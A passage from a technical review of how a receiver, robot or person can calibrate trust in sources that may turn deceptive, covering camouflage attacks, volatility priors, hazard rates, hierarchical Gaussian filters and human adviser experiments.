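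The receiver must also leave the source's earlier reports out of the comparison. Otherwise, after one lie the receiver believes 3.6, so a second report of 4 would again appear off by only 0.4. A patient source could move the belief far from the truth in small steps.

Under this rule, an attacker that knows nothing about the crates can still earn trust by repeating what the receiver already believes. In a network where agents broadcast their beliefs, it could learn what to repeat just by listening. People seem susceptible to the same tactic. In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable when the sources' claims matched what participants had expected.

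Scoring reports against independent evidence, such as a later sensor reading or a report from an unconnected source, avoids rewarding flattery and gives an honest source credit for being right about something unexpected. The noise in that evidence still hides small lies, as the half-metre example shows. An attacker could also tell the truth about every crate the receiver is likely to check and lie about the rest, so the receiver would have to make its checks hard to predict.

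The receiver also has to know how reliable the evidence is. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants chose between options and received feedback from agents of different credibility. They knew that one agent lied half the time, which made its feedback pure noise. They were still more likely to repeat a choice after that agent had approved it, and they chose less accurately as a result. A receiver that made the same mistake would score its sources against feedback that carries no information.

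### When agreement stands in for an outcome

For some claims, the receiver can never observe an outcome and may have little independent evidence. Hahn and colleagues discuss a belief-based strategy for such cases. If a stranger reports that the Earth is flat, the listener becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and considers the stranger less reliable. Several philosophers have defended this as the rational response.

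Hahn and colleagues simulated populations of 30 to 90 agents trying to determine whether a single claim was true. The agents received occasional evidence of their own and heard from their neighbours. Some populations adjusted their trust using belief-based scoring, while others gave every source a fixed reliability of 66%. Both groups ended up with about equally accurate beliefs.

They were also more polarised, meaning that a population more often contained both an agent nearly certain that the claim was true and another nearly certain that it was false. Two agents with opposite opinions score the same source in opposite directions, so new evidence can drive them further apart. Hahn and colleagues also gave each agent a "shadow" that received the same evidence but never communicated. Shadows with belief-based scoring sometimes polarised, but those with fixed trust never did. Although none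 of these agents lied, combining belief-based scoring with communication could polarise a population by more than the sum of the two separate effects, especially in larger networks.

*Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022) goes further by simulating active-inference agents that form beliefs about which of two rival ideas is correct in a world where no fact settles the question. At each of 100 time steps, every agent posts one of two hashtags to show which idea it favours and reads a post from one neighbour. It assumes that posts carry more information when the neighbour's belief is correct. Since it can judge correctness only by its own opinion, it expects to learn most from neighbours who agree with it. Albarracin and colleagues set the strength of this "epistemic confirmation bias" in advance, so agents do not use a neighbour's track record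 to learn how much weight to give it.

In a small demonstration by Albarracin and colleagues, one agent could read two neighbours who always posted opposite hashtags. When the agent had a strong bias, it became highly certain of one idea, most likely the one favoured by the neighbour it had read first. The researchers then ran networks of 15 agents, 100 times per setting, and measured polarisation as the difference between the agents' highest and lowest confidence in one of the ideas at the end of a run.

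Sparse networks could polarise into opposing camps at every strength of bias. Adding connections made polarisation less common and had a larger effect than the bias did. But with a strong bias, most runs could still polarise even when any two agents had an 80% chance of a direct link. Agents that formed a habit of reading the same neighbours polarised more.

Agents with a weak bias polarised more if they believed their neighbours' opinions changed easily, while the belief made no clear difference with a strong bias. Albarracin and colleagues had predicted that the belief would reduce polarisation because agents would keep checking on everyone. The agents did return to their neighbours more often, which suggests that checking a source more often is of little use if the receiver can compare the source's reports only with its own opinion. The belief concerned neighbours' opinions, not their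 honesty, so the result doesn't tell us how a receiver would fare if it expected sources to defect.

Agents can also mistake their own beliefs, repeated back to them, for independent confirmation. Çatal and colleagues simulated two agents searching a network of locations for an object. Both started with a slight belief that it was at location 11 or 13, and the simulation restricted their movements so that they could gather no further evidence. As they exchanged posterior beliefs, both grew steadily more confident because they counted their common prior again with every exchange. Wu and colleagues designed their scheme to avoid this error.

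For example, if two agents both start with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a location, and each adds the other's log probabilities to its own at every exchange, the odds square each time. Over three exchanges they rise to 4, then 16, then 256 to 1, although neither agent has observed anything.

In another simulation, four agents began with a strong but mistaken belief that the object was at location 1. They could move freely, and all of them eventually visited the location and did not see the object there. They still couldn't rule the location out, because the beliefs each agent received from the other three outweighed what it had seen itself. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt.

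Their remedy is for each agent to share only the likelihood of its latest observation, much like the evidence increments of Wu and colleagues. With this change, neither problem occurred under the same starting conditions. In ordinary searches, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors, and both did better than agents that did not communicate.

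Likelihood sharing would also help a receiver check one source against another. Suppose that after the lie about the crate, the receiver passes its belief of 3.6 to a third robot whose own sensor reads 0. If the third robot gives the message a precision of 9 and its own sensor a precision of 1, its belief moves to 3.24. The receiver would get 0 if it asked for the third robot's latest observation, but 3.24 if it asked for its posterior, which would make the lie appear to be off by only 0.76 metres. However, a liar can still invent an observation, and Çatal and colleagues leave adversaries to future work.

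### How much harm a camouflage attack does

A receiver that can reliably check reports after the fact can use even a liar's reports. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) used this idea in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?* to compare camouflage attacks with every other way of mixing truth and lies over time. They concluded that camouflage is far from the most harmful.

In their model, an adviser rates a series of n targets, such as online sellers, as good or bad. Each target is equally likely to be either. With probability p the adviser is honest and reports what it observed. Otherwise it is an attacker, which may choose between truth and lies according to its own past behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure harm by how much information the ratings withhold. If H(O) is the user's uncertainty about an observation, in bits, and H(O | R) is the uncertainty left after the rating,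 then

information leakage = H(O) − H(O | R)

An adviser known to be honest leaks one bit per rating, and a more harmful attack leaks less.

The result depends on how well the user can tell afterward whether past ratings were true. Blind users never find out, aware users always find out before the next rating arrives, and general users find out with some accuracy q between these extremes.

An attacker gains nothing by giving blind users a run of honest ratings, because these users can't notice the honesty and get accurate information in the meantime. If at least half of the advisers are honest, the most harmful strategy against blind users is to lie every time.

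For aware users, Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can make all n ratings worthless only if p is at most 1/2ⁿ. With five ratings, no more than one adviser in 32 could be honest. When honest advisers are more common than that, the most harmful strategy is the same whatever their share. An attacker that has told the truth i times and has not yet lied should tell the truth again with probability

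(2ⁿ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ − 1) / (2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1)

Until the attacker first lies, the formula sets its chance of telling the truth on each rating. For five ratings, these chances are 48%, 47%, 43%, 33% and zero, so even at the start it is slightly more likely to lie. After its first lie, it should choose between truth and lies by tossing a fair coin. This amounts to picking at random from the 31 patterns of truth and lies that contain at least one lie.

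The table applies Wang and colleagues' formulas to five ratings, assuming half of all advisers are honest. Full information would be five bits.

| Attacker's strategy | Bits leaked to a blind user | Bits leaked to an aware user |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest ratings, then one lie | 4 | 4 |
| One honest rating, then four lies | 1 | 4 |
| Five lies | 0 | 4 |
| Most harmful strategy for that user | 0 | 1.5 |

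Against an aware user, it makes no difference when a camouflage attacker switches from truth to lies. The first lie exposes it, and since it lies every time from then on, the user can believe the opposite of each later rating. The user lacks only the knowledge of whether this adviser is an attacker, which is at most one bit of information however long the series of ratings. An attacker that mixes truth and lies unpredictably withholds more information, because even after exposing it, the user can't be sure whether its next rating is true.

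For general users, Wang and colleagues searched numerically for the most harmful strategies over two and five ratings. They found that a small chance of honesty at the start can increase the harm, but this chance never exceeds one half in the worst attack.

These results describe what a user could learn if it knew how attackers behave. The Beta counter in the last section lacks that knowledge, and although it is told afterward whether each report was true, it still treated the liar as reliable for twelve reports. Participants in Schulz and colleagues' experiments learned to infer the opposite of what a liar reported when they saw the right answers, but with noisy feedback they mostly just learned to ignore the liar.

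Reading a liar's reports in reverse also works best when there are only two possible answers. If the crate could be in any of twenty bays, knowing that a report is false rules out only one. This provides 0.07 bits of information, compared with 4.3 bits from a report known to be true. A false report can reveal more if the liar follows a pattern, such as always naming the next bay.

The measure also counts every report equally, regardless of what is at stake. Suppose one source in a hundred is an attacker that sends fifty accurate reports about which of two bays holds the crate, then lies once. By Wang and colleagues' formula, an aware receiver loses 0.08 bits out of 51, all on the last report. The attack therefore counts as almost harmless, even if only the last report mattered.

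## Expecting a source to change: volatility priors

The Beta counter was slow to detect a defection because it treated a source's reliability as fixed. A receiver can instead estimate volatility, which is how fast the source's underlying reliability is changing. A volatility prior is what the receiver assumes about that speed before seeing the source's record.

Some models let a source's reliability drift slightly after each report. Others keep it constant until it jumps, and these need a hazard rate, which is the assumed probability at each report that an honest source turns dishonest. If a dishonest source always lies, a hazard rate of 1% keeps the expected accuracy of the next report at or below 99%, however long the record. But honest sources also make mistakes, so the receiver has to decide whether a false report is a stray error or the start of a new pattern.

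### Noise or change?

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, explain why this decision is hard. They start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy observations. Its learning rate is

learning rate = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the uncertainty left over from earlier observations, v is the variance of the quantity's own movement between observations (volatility), and s is the variance of the noise in each observation. Volatility raises the learning rate because old estimates go out of date, while noise lowers it because each observation is less reliable. Both make observations more surprising, so the receiver can't tell from surprise alone whether to raise or lower its learning rate.

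In the warehouse, suppose the receiver tracks the source's offset, the average amount by which its reports overshoot, and subtracts it from each new report. After fifty honest reports, the receiver estimates an offset of zero and, as before, gives the reports a precision of 9, or an expected error variance of 0.11. Two receivers with these same estimates could still divide the variance differently. A "noise reader" attributes 0.10 to noise and 0.01 to uncertainty about the current offset, so its learning rate is 0.1. A "change reader" reverses these amounts, so its learning rate is 0.9.

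The source now adds four metres to every report. Both receivers are equally surprised and move their belief about the first crate by 3.6 metres. After they learn the truth, the noise reader raises its estimate of the offset to 0.4 metres, and the change reader raises its own to 3.6 metres.

| Lie | Offset subtracted by noise reader (m) | Shift in its belief (m) | Offset subtracted by change reader (m) | Shift in its belief (m) |
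|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.24 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 2.92 | 3.96 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 2.62 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

If the lies continue, the shifts add up to 36 metres for the noise reader and 4 metres for the change reader. A defector gains a great deal if the receiver treats its lies as random error. The example exaggerates the gain somewhat because it holds both variances fixed. A noise reader that also revised its estimate of the noise, as the Gamma rule does, would give the later reports less weight.

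The change reader has its own weaknesses. If an honest source makes a single one-metre error, the change reader subtracts 0.9 metres from the next report, even though that report is accurate, and misplaces the crate by 0.81 metres. The noise reader misplaces it by 0.09 metres. A liar could add four metres to one report and subtract four from the next. The second lie would shift the change reader's estimate by 6.84 metres and the noise reader's by only 3.96.

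A receiver can distinguish noise from change by the order of the errors. Piray and Daw show that volatility makes neighbouring observations more alike, while noise makes them less alike. Two four-metre errors in a row suggest a change, while a four-metre error followed by an accurate report suggests noise. A receiver can't make this comparison after a single lie, so the first lie is ambiguous even to an ideal learner. A defector can prolong the ambiguity by scattering single lies among accurate reports.

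Piray and Daw's model estimates volatility and noise together by running many Kalman filters, each with different guesses of the two variances. It reproduces two results from animal experiments that had seemed to conflict. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a tone, and then heard the tone a few times without a shock, learned faster when the shock later grew stronger. But animals that had been rewarded after only half the presentations of a cue took longer to stop responding once the rewards ended. In the model, a break in a regular pattern raises estimated volatility, whereas steady irregularity raises estimated noise.

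This suggests that a source planning to defect can sometimes do better by making a few errors during its honest period than by keeping a spotless record. The errors would lower the source's precision, but they would also make its later lies look like more errors of the same kind. None of these experiments involved a deceptive source, so this is an inference from the model.

### Three levels of belief about an adviser

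The basic Kalman filter needs someone to supply the volatility. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Mathys and colleagues introduced in 2011, learns it from experience. Its belief updates use the same precision-weighted prediction errors as active inference, but it doesn't choose actions by expected free energy. Researchers who fit it to people's behaviour add a separate rule to turn beliefs into choices.

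Charlton, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, give the equations for a person who receives advice. The model has three levels:

- the accuracy of this piece of advice, which is either right or wrong
- the adviser's current tendency to help, a number on an unbounded scale that an S-shaped curve converts into the probability that the next advice will be right
- the volatility, or how fast that tendency is changing, on a logarithmic scale

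Each level controls the one below it. The volatility determines how large a step the adviser's tendency is likely to take between one piece of advice and the next, and the tendency determines how likely the advice is to be right. Learning runs the other way, from the outcome upwards. At each level,

change in belief ∝ prediction error × (precision of the prediction below / precision of the belief here)

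This is the same weighting that gave the first crate report a learning rate of nine tenths. For the step from a single outcome to the adviser's tendency, the rule reduces to the prediction error divided by the precision of the updated belief. If p is the probability that the receiver had given to accurate advice, that precision is

1 / (old variance + expected change) + p(1 − p)

Suppose that after a run of good advice, the receiver gives the next advice a 90% chance of being right, and its belief about the adviser's tendency has a variance of 0.5. It then receives false advice, so the prediction error is −0.9. If it expected the tendency to change little, with a variance of 0.1 per report, its confidence in the next advice falls from 90% to 84%. If it expected more change, with a variance of 2 per report, its confidence falls to 59%.

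After this update, the third level compares how far the belief about the adviser moved with how far the volatility estimate implied it would move. For the receiver that expected little change, the false advice produces a volatility prediction error of +0.39, whereas accurate advice would have produced −0.05. The volatility estimate therefore rises sharply after a lie and falls slightly after each honest report.

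Three parameters determine how an individual receiver responds:

- **Tonic rate** is the baseline amount of change that the receiver expects whatever the adviser has done lately. A higher tonic rate makes it react more strongly to the first lie, and to every honest mistake.
- **Coupling** is how strongly the current volatility estimate adjusts that baseline. With no coupling, surprises at the third level can't speed up learning about the adviser. With strong coupling, the receiver reacts more to the second and third lies if the first has raised its volatility estimate.
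- **Meta-volatility** is how quickly the receiver thinks volatility itself can change. It determines how far the first lie raises the volatility estimate, so its main effect on the response to a defection comes one report later.

This order of events leaves the receiver open to a camouflage attack. The receiver responds to the first lie using a volatility estimate that the honest reports have pushed down. If the estimate has fallen well below zero on its logarithmic scale, strong coupling even weakens that response. A patient source can thus teach the receiver that the source is both accurate and stable.

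A variant called the mean-reverting filter limits this second lesson. After each report, the volatility estimate moves part of the way towards a fixed equilibrium, regardless of what the adviser did. In the studies described below, the researchers set that fraction to a tenth, so with neutral evidence half of any gap would close within seven reports. A receiver with a high equilibrium would still expect some change even after a long run of honest reports. The researchers designed the variant to describe people's beliefs and did not test it as a defence.

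Piray and Daw (2020) present a simpler volatility learner in *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*. It extends the Kalman filter with a second error-correcting rule for volatility, and they report that it fitted human choices better than the alternatives they tried. It would have the vulnerability just described, because it also learns volatility from the source's behaviour.

### Advisers with a reason to turn

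In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) ran the human experiment closest to a trust-building-then-defection attack. They paired 32 young men who had never met, with one of each pair as the player and the other as the adviser. Over 192 trials, the player predicted whether a lottery would come out blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25. The adviser received an 80% accurate hint about the result, then held up a blue or green card.

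The player gained a point for each correct prediction and lost one for each error or missed trial. He won a bonus of 10 Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points and 20 for finishing above 115. The adviser won 20 francs if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, and 10 if he finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had an incentive to help until the player's score reached 35, and then to mislead him to keep it in the lower range. If that failed, the adviser could help again and aim for the higher range. The players didn't know these ranges, but the researchers told them truthfully that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change.

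Errors in the hints made a dishonest adviser harder to detect. Honest advice was wrong one time in five, and deliberately misleading advice would be wrong four times in five, so each wrong card multiplies the odds that the adviser is misleading by only four. A player who started out 99 to 1 confident that the adviser was helping would need to see four wrong cards in a row before deception became the more likely explanation. If the hints had been right 98% of the time, two would have been enough.

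Diaconescu and colleagues fitted twelve models to the players' choices. The best was a three-level filter that combined the advice with the pie chart. It beat both the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account in which the learning rate never changes, and a version of the filter with fixed volatility. The probability that it describes more people in the population than any other model compared (its exceedance probability) was 0.9975. Eight times during the game, players also rated the adviser as helpful, misleading or uninformative. The filter's estimates matched these ratings, but the Rescorla-Wagner estimates did not.

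In the winning model, volatility also affects how firmly players act on their beliefs. A player who is 70% sure that the advice is right follows it almost every time when the adviser seems stable, but might follow it only about 70% of the time when the adviser seems changeable. This resembles lowering policy precision. A player who has noticed something odd therefore becomes less committed to the advice before he has made up his mind about the adviser.

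Nine of the 16 advisers helped at first and misled later, as the payments encouraged them to do. After 80 trials, a player paired with one of these advisers, whom Diaconescu and colleagues present as a typical player, expected accurate advice about 90% of the time, and his estimate of the adviser's volatility had fallen. When the adviser began to mislead him, his learning rate rose and his trust dropped. Another player took much longer to adjust. His adviser's early behaviour had matched what he expected from the start, and his low meta-volatility kept his volatility estimate from rising quickly.

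None of these nine advisers reached the 20-franc range. The only advisers who did came from a group of three whose advice was nearly useless throughout, being right 56% of the time. The remaining four helped from start to finish because they thought it fair for both men to win 10 francs.

The scoring helps explain why betrayal worked so poorly. A player who ignored the adviser and followed the pie chart would be right about 65% of the time and finish with around 58 points. An adviser who helped for the first sixty trials could raise the player's score to 35, but the player could then gain about 40 more points over the rest of the game by following the pie chart alone. To hold the score below 50, the adviser had to keep deceiving the player for more than a hundred trials. In the warehouse attack, a single lie may be enough. The experiment therefore shows that people can catch a sustained betrayal,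 but not that they can avoid the first loss.

The warning about changing intentions gave every player a reason to expect volatility, so the results don't show whether people would track it unprompted. The models also didn't represent players thinking about what the adviser thought of them, an omission that Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge.

In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from six decks, each containing advice that was right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players could see which deck he used. The three-level filter again beat the simpler models, so people track volatility in unintentional advice too. But on a scale where 1 means ignoring the pie chart, they gave this advice a weight of 0.28, compared with 0.39 in the main game. They also predicted only 64% of outcomes correctly, compared with 73%. Unlike in the main game, the evidence did not favour a link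 between volatility and how firmly they acted.

The game grew out of one that Behrens and colleagues published in 2008, in which a computer generated advice that participants believed came from a person. Diaconescu and colleagues removed the deception and let real advisers choose their own strategies. Behrens and colleagues also designed a reward-learning task that compares 120 stable trials with 170 volatile ones. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) reports that, under one fitting method, learning rates in this task did not differ significantly between the two blocks, and suggests the unequal block lengths as a possible reason.

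### People who mistake one for the other

A player in the adviser game could also have been learning about noise. Charlton and colleagues, who used recordings of the original advisers, acknowledge that the game can't fully separate volatility from noise. The outcomes are binary, and the recorded advisers were not perfectly consistent even while trying to help or to mislead. The filter doesn't estimate noise separately, so some of the volatility it estimates may be noise.

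Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, varied noise and volatility independently in a task without an adviser. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's wandering created the volatility, and the wind created the noise. Across 2,532 people, learning rates rose when the bird wandered more and fell when the wind grew stronger, as they should under a Kalman filter.

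Many individuals departed from this average. Fang and Piray identified 315 "volatility-blind" learners, about one in eight, whose learning rates fell when volatility rose, apparently because they mistook real changes for noise. Another 349 "stochasticity-blind" learners raised their learning rates when noise rose, apparently mistaking noise for change. Only 526 people clearly responded in the right direction to both, and the rest fell into none of these groups. Some people may have landed in a group by chance, since the groups come from the extremes of a large sample. To exclude inattentive participants, Fang and Piray required people in each "blind" group to respond clearly to the other factor.

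A defector would benefit from a volatility-blind receiver, which learns more slowly just as the source begins to change. A stochasticity-blind receiver would react quickly to a defection but would also treat an honest source's mistakes as signs of defection. In Fang and Piray's sample, the volatility-blind group scored higher on symptoms related to gambling and other behavioural addictions, and the stochasticity-blind group scored higher on anxiety and depression.

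Expecting too much change may also cause problems in social settings. Hauke, Wobmann and colleagues (2024), in *Altered Perception of Environmental Volatility During Social Learning in Emerging Psychosis*, gave the recorded adviser game to 18 people in a first episode of psychosis, 19 at high risk of one and 19 healthy controls. They were interested in paranoid delusions, unfounded beliefs that others intend harm. The advice was steadily helpful at first and then switched rapidly between helpful and misleading. Both clinical groups made smaller adjustments than the controls to how often they followed the advice (p = 0.008 for the overall difference).

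The standard filter best described the controls, with a protected exceedance probability (an exceedance probability that allows for chance differences between models) of 96.6%. The mean-reverting filter best described the first-episode group, at 99.95%. That group also had a higher volatility equilibrium than the controls, meaning they came to see the adviser as increasingly changeable. Hauke and colleagues found this difference significant after correcting for comparing three groups (p = 0.017), but the overall effect was not significant after they corrected for testing seven parameters (p = 0.14). The link between a high equilibrium and frequent paranoid thoughts was also no longer significant after correction, with p rising from 0.034 to 0.20.

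Hauke and colleagues' simulations show the trade-off more directly. Artificial agents with a high volatility equilibrium adapted faster while the adviser was alternating between very helpful and very misleading advice, but they overreacted to stray errors in the calmer trials that followed. A designer who raised a receiver's volatility equilibrium to catch defectors faster would also make the receiver overreact to stray errors in calm periods.

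### How far to trust the estimates

The parameters these studies compare between people are hard to measure reliably. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 healthy people play the adviser game twice, two weeks apart. They measured agreement between the sessions with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when each person's two scores match perfectly and is considered poor below 0.5. Of the seven parameters, only decision noise scored above 0.5, at 0.56. Coupling scored 0.04, rising to 0.40 when the researchers left out four influential participants.

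Part of the problem is the method. When Karvelis and colleagues simulated players with known parameters and tried to recover them from the simulated choices, recovery was only 0.44 for coupling, compared with 0.96 for tonic rate. Real people's tonic rates still agreed poorly between sessions, so most of that disagreement probably came from the people. Mood or changes of strategy might explain it, but the study didn't measure either. Participants also followed the advice more in the second session, but didn't predict any more accurately. Karvelis and colleagues suggest that some may have suspected a trick the first time.

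The averages are more reliable. Participants rated the adviser as more helpful when he actually was, and the model's estimates agreed with their ratings. The game can therefore support the claim that people in general adjust to a changing adviser, but it gives little basis for calling a particular person slow to detect betrayal or for copying one person's coupling into an artificial receiver.

It is also unclear which filter describes healthy people. Charlton and colleagues fitted both versions to 43 healthy participants over 170 trials and found that the mean-reverting filter was the better model, with a protected exceedance probability of 99.9%. Karvelis and colleagues found the same, although less decisively in the first session. Hauke and colleagues had earlier found that the standard filter better described their 19 controls. These results are not independent, because all three groups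 of participants came from the same larger project in Basel, but they make it harder to treat the mean-reverting filter as a mark of psychosis.

Charlton and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp to see whether the brain computes these quantities in the order the filter implies. Activity related to errors about the advice peaked 445 milliseconds after the outcome, and activity related to errors about volatility peaked at 535 milliseconds, consistent with that order. But a signal related to the precision of the volatility estimate appeared at about 320 milliseconds, earlier than the filter predicts. They also found no significant group effect for the precision of beliefs about the adviser.

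In this version of the game, the adviser was steadily helpful for the first 34 trials and the last 34. Charlton and colleagues found that brain responses in the last phase differed from those in the first, but they detected no difference between the last phase and the volatile one before it. The fitted volatility equilibrium was also higher, on average, than the model's starting value. Both results suggest that participants still expected the adviser to change after his advice had become steady again, although 34 trials may have been too few for them to notice.

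## Fast detection against false alarms

A receiver that expects its sources to change detects a defector sooner, but it also stops trusting honest sources more often. The detection delay is the number of reports between a source's defection and the point when the receiver stops trusting it. A false alarm occurs when the receiver stops trusting a source that is still honest. The tradeoff between detection delay and false alarms depends on how the receiver expects sources to change.

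### Slow drift

Suppose the receiver checks and scores every report. The scores scatter around the source's current reliability with a variance of 1. An honest source averages 2 and a defector averages 0. The receiver estimates the source's average with a Kalman filter, which allows for drift in reliability, and withdraws its trust when the estimate falls below 1.

*Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, which fits the same filter to people's choices, also sets the noise variance to 1, because only the ratios between the variances matter. The assumed drift variance per report, v, then determines the learning rate that the filter settles into:

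learning rate = (√(v² + 4v) − v) / 2

The table compares a receiver that expects little drift with one that expects a lot.

| Assumed drift variance | Learning rate | Reports until trust halves after defection | Variance of the estimate for a stable source | How often an honest source is below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 7 | 0.05 | 1 report in 260,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.24 | 1 report in 47 |

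The second receiver typically detects the defector five reports sooner, but noise alone regularly pushes its estimate of an honest source below the cut-off. The number of reports until trust halves, multiplied by the variance of the estimate, is about 0.35 for both receivers. This product barely changes unless the learning rate is very high, so halving the delay roughly doubles the variance.

A receiver that assumes a fixed drift variance also adapts slowly to sudden changes. With a drift variance of 0.01, it expects reliability to move by about 0.1 between reports. A defection moves reliability by 2, twenty times as far, but the receiver still corrects only 9.5% of each error. The hierarchical Gaussian filter can raise its learning rate after a surprise, but it also models change as drift. A receiver that expects sudden jumps, such as defections, can respond to them much faster.

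### A ceiling on trust

Suppose that honest sources are right 95% of the time and defectors 5% of the time, and that a source that defects never becomes honest again. The receiver assumes a hazard rate of h and updates the odds that the source has defected as follows:

new odds = (old odds + h) / (1 − h) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for defection is 0.95/0.05, or 19, for a false report and 1/19 for an accurate one. Accurate reports can push the odds of defection close to zero, but the receiver adds the hazard rate h again before the next report. The odds in favour of honesty therefore never exceed (1 − h)/h when a report arrives. If h is 1%, the ceiling is 99 to 1.

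A source reaches this ceiling quickly. If the receiver gives a new source even odds of being honest, three accurate reports raise the odds to 92 to 1, and the next forty-seven raise them only to 94 to 1. An attacker therefore gains almost nothing by sending more than three accurate reports before defecting. Any hazard rate above zero creates a ceiling, and a lower rate raises it.

After a long honest run, successive false reports raise the probability of defection as follows:

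| False reports in a row | Hazard rate 0.01 | Hazard rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Suppose again that the receiver's own sensor favours the correct bay by 4 to 1. With a hazard rate of 0.01, only the first lie outweighs the sensor, and with a hazard rate of 0.001, the first two do. When the receiver used the Beta counter and had fifty accurate reports on record, twelve lies outweighed the sensor.

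No reasonable hazard rate would make the receiver reject a defector's first lie. To believe its sensor over that lie, the receiver would have to assume a hazard rate of about 16%, and it would then never believe a source over the sensor, however accurate the source was. A receiver that lets trusted sources correct its mistakes will therefore accept at least one lie from a defector.

### When an honest source errs twice

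Honest sources in this example make a mistake in one report out of twenty. Two mistakes in a row occur about once in 420 reports, and three in a row about once in 8,400. If the receiver withdraws trust when defection becomes more likely than not, it loses an honest source about every 420 reports at a hazard rate of 0.01. A hazard rate of 0.001 makes such losses roughly twenty times rarer and delays detection of a blatant liar by only one report.

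The mistake does harm even if the receiver keeps listening. After two errors in a row, a receiver with a hazard rate of 0.01 expects the next report to be false with a probability of 77%. The source is still honest, so the report is 95% likely to be right, but the receiver treats it as 3.4-to-1 evidence for the other bay. If the sensor and the report both indicate the correct bay, the receiver favours that bay by only 1.2 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 at a hazard rate of 0.001. Accurate reports repair the damage quickly, but only if the receiver is still listening. One accurate report lowers the probability it assigns to defection from 80% to 18%, and another lowers it to about 1%.

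The receiver can also change the probability at which it withdraws trust. Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* describes Albert Shiryaev's result that, when the hazard rate is constant, the best policy is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability of a change passes a fixed level. The receiver needs more evidence if the hazard rate is lower or the alarm level is higher. Since each false report multiplies the odds of defection by 19, assuming that defection is 19 times rarer delays the alarm by only one false report. Lies are this easy to detect only because a defector in this example lies almost every time.

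People seem to limit their confidence in a similar way. In *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating*, participants predicted which of two sources would produce the next tone, and the researchers fitted a hazard rate to each person's predictions. Their model lets the active source switch back and forth, and its odds have the same ceiling of (1 − h)/h in both directions. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives this kind of model, in which weak beliefs fade between observations and strong ones stop growing, and reports that people's choices in two tasks were consistent with it.

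*Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* compared participants from a larger community sample with two simple rules. The first adds up all the evidence equally, which is right only if nothing ever changes. The second uses only the latest observation, which is right only when the hazard rate is 50%. Of the participants, 76.7% were more accurate than the first rule and 87.8% more accurate than the second. These tasks used impersonal signals, so they show that people can allow for change but don't show whether people expect it from someone they trust.

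### Choosing between sources that change

The same ceiling appears in a branch of machine learning that makes no assumption about honesty. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, consider a learner that hears predictions from several "experts", any of which may be the best for a while. Their fixed-share algorithm keeps one weight per expert. After each round it reduces the weights of experts that predicted badly, then moves a fixed share of every expert's weight to the others. This second step prevents any expert from holding all the weight or losing all of its own.

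Suppose two robots report on every crate. For fifty rounds one is right and the other is wrong, and then they swap. With the likelihoods from the last example and a share of 1%, the newly accurate robot has the larger weight two rounds after the swap. Without sharing, it would need fifty-one rounds.

In *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, Bousquet treats each expert's loss as a negative log-likelihood. Fixed share is then Bayesian updating by a learner who believes the best expert changes with a constant probability per round, so the share is a hazard rate. Bousquet also proposes a way to tune the share automatically instead of fixing it in advance. This tuning adds the same loss as learning a coin's bias from its tosses, but it needs memory that grows with the number of experts times the number of rounds.

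Herbster and Warmuth compare their learner with someone who knows in hindsight which expert to follow in each stretch of rounds. If there are n experts, the best expert changes k times, and no round costs more than 1, the learner's extra loss is of the order of

k ln n + k ln(L / k)

where L is the loss of the person with hindsight. The extra loss doesn't depend on how many rounds there are. Guarantees of this kind hold for any sequence of events, including one that an attacker has arranged, which makes them attractive for a receiver facing deception. But the comparison is with the best available source. If every source lies in the same round, following the best of them is no help. The limit of 1 on each round's loss also matters, since an attacker may save its lie for the round with the highest stakes.

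### Discarding an outdated record

The receiver in the two-bay example knows how often defectors lie. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that needs no such knowledge. The receiver keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of reports since the source last changed. For each run length it also keeps a separate estimate of the source's behaviour, using only the reports in that run. When a new report arrives, the receiver does the following:

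1. It calculates how well each run length predicted the report.
2. It multiplies each run length's probability by that figure.
3. It moves a fraction of each probability, equal to the hazard rate, to a run length of zero, and lets the rest grow by one.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Adams and MacKay use a constant hazard rate of 1/λ, where λ is the average number of observations between changes. A smaller λ makes the method more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) notes. In one demonstration, they track the size of daily movements in the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, with λ set to 250. They use a Gamma distribution to represent uncertainty about the precision of these movements, so their method amounts to running the Gamma rule once for each possible starting date.

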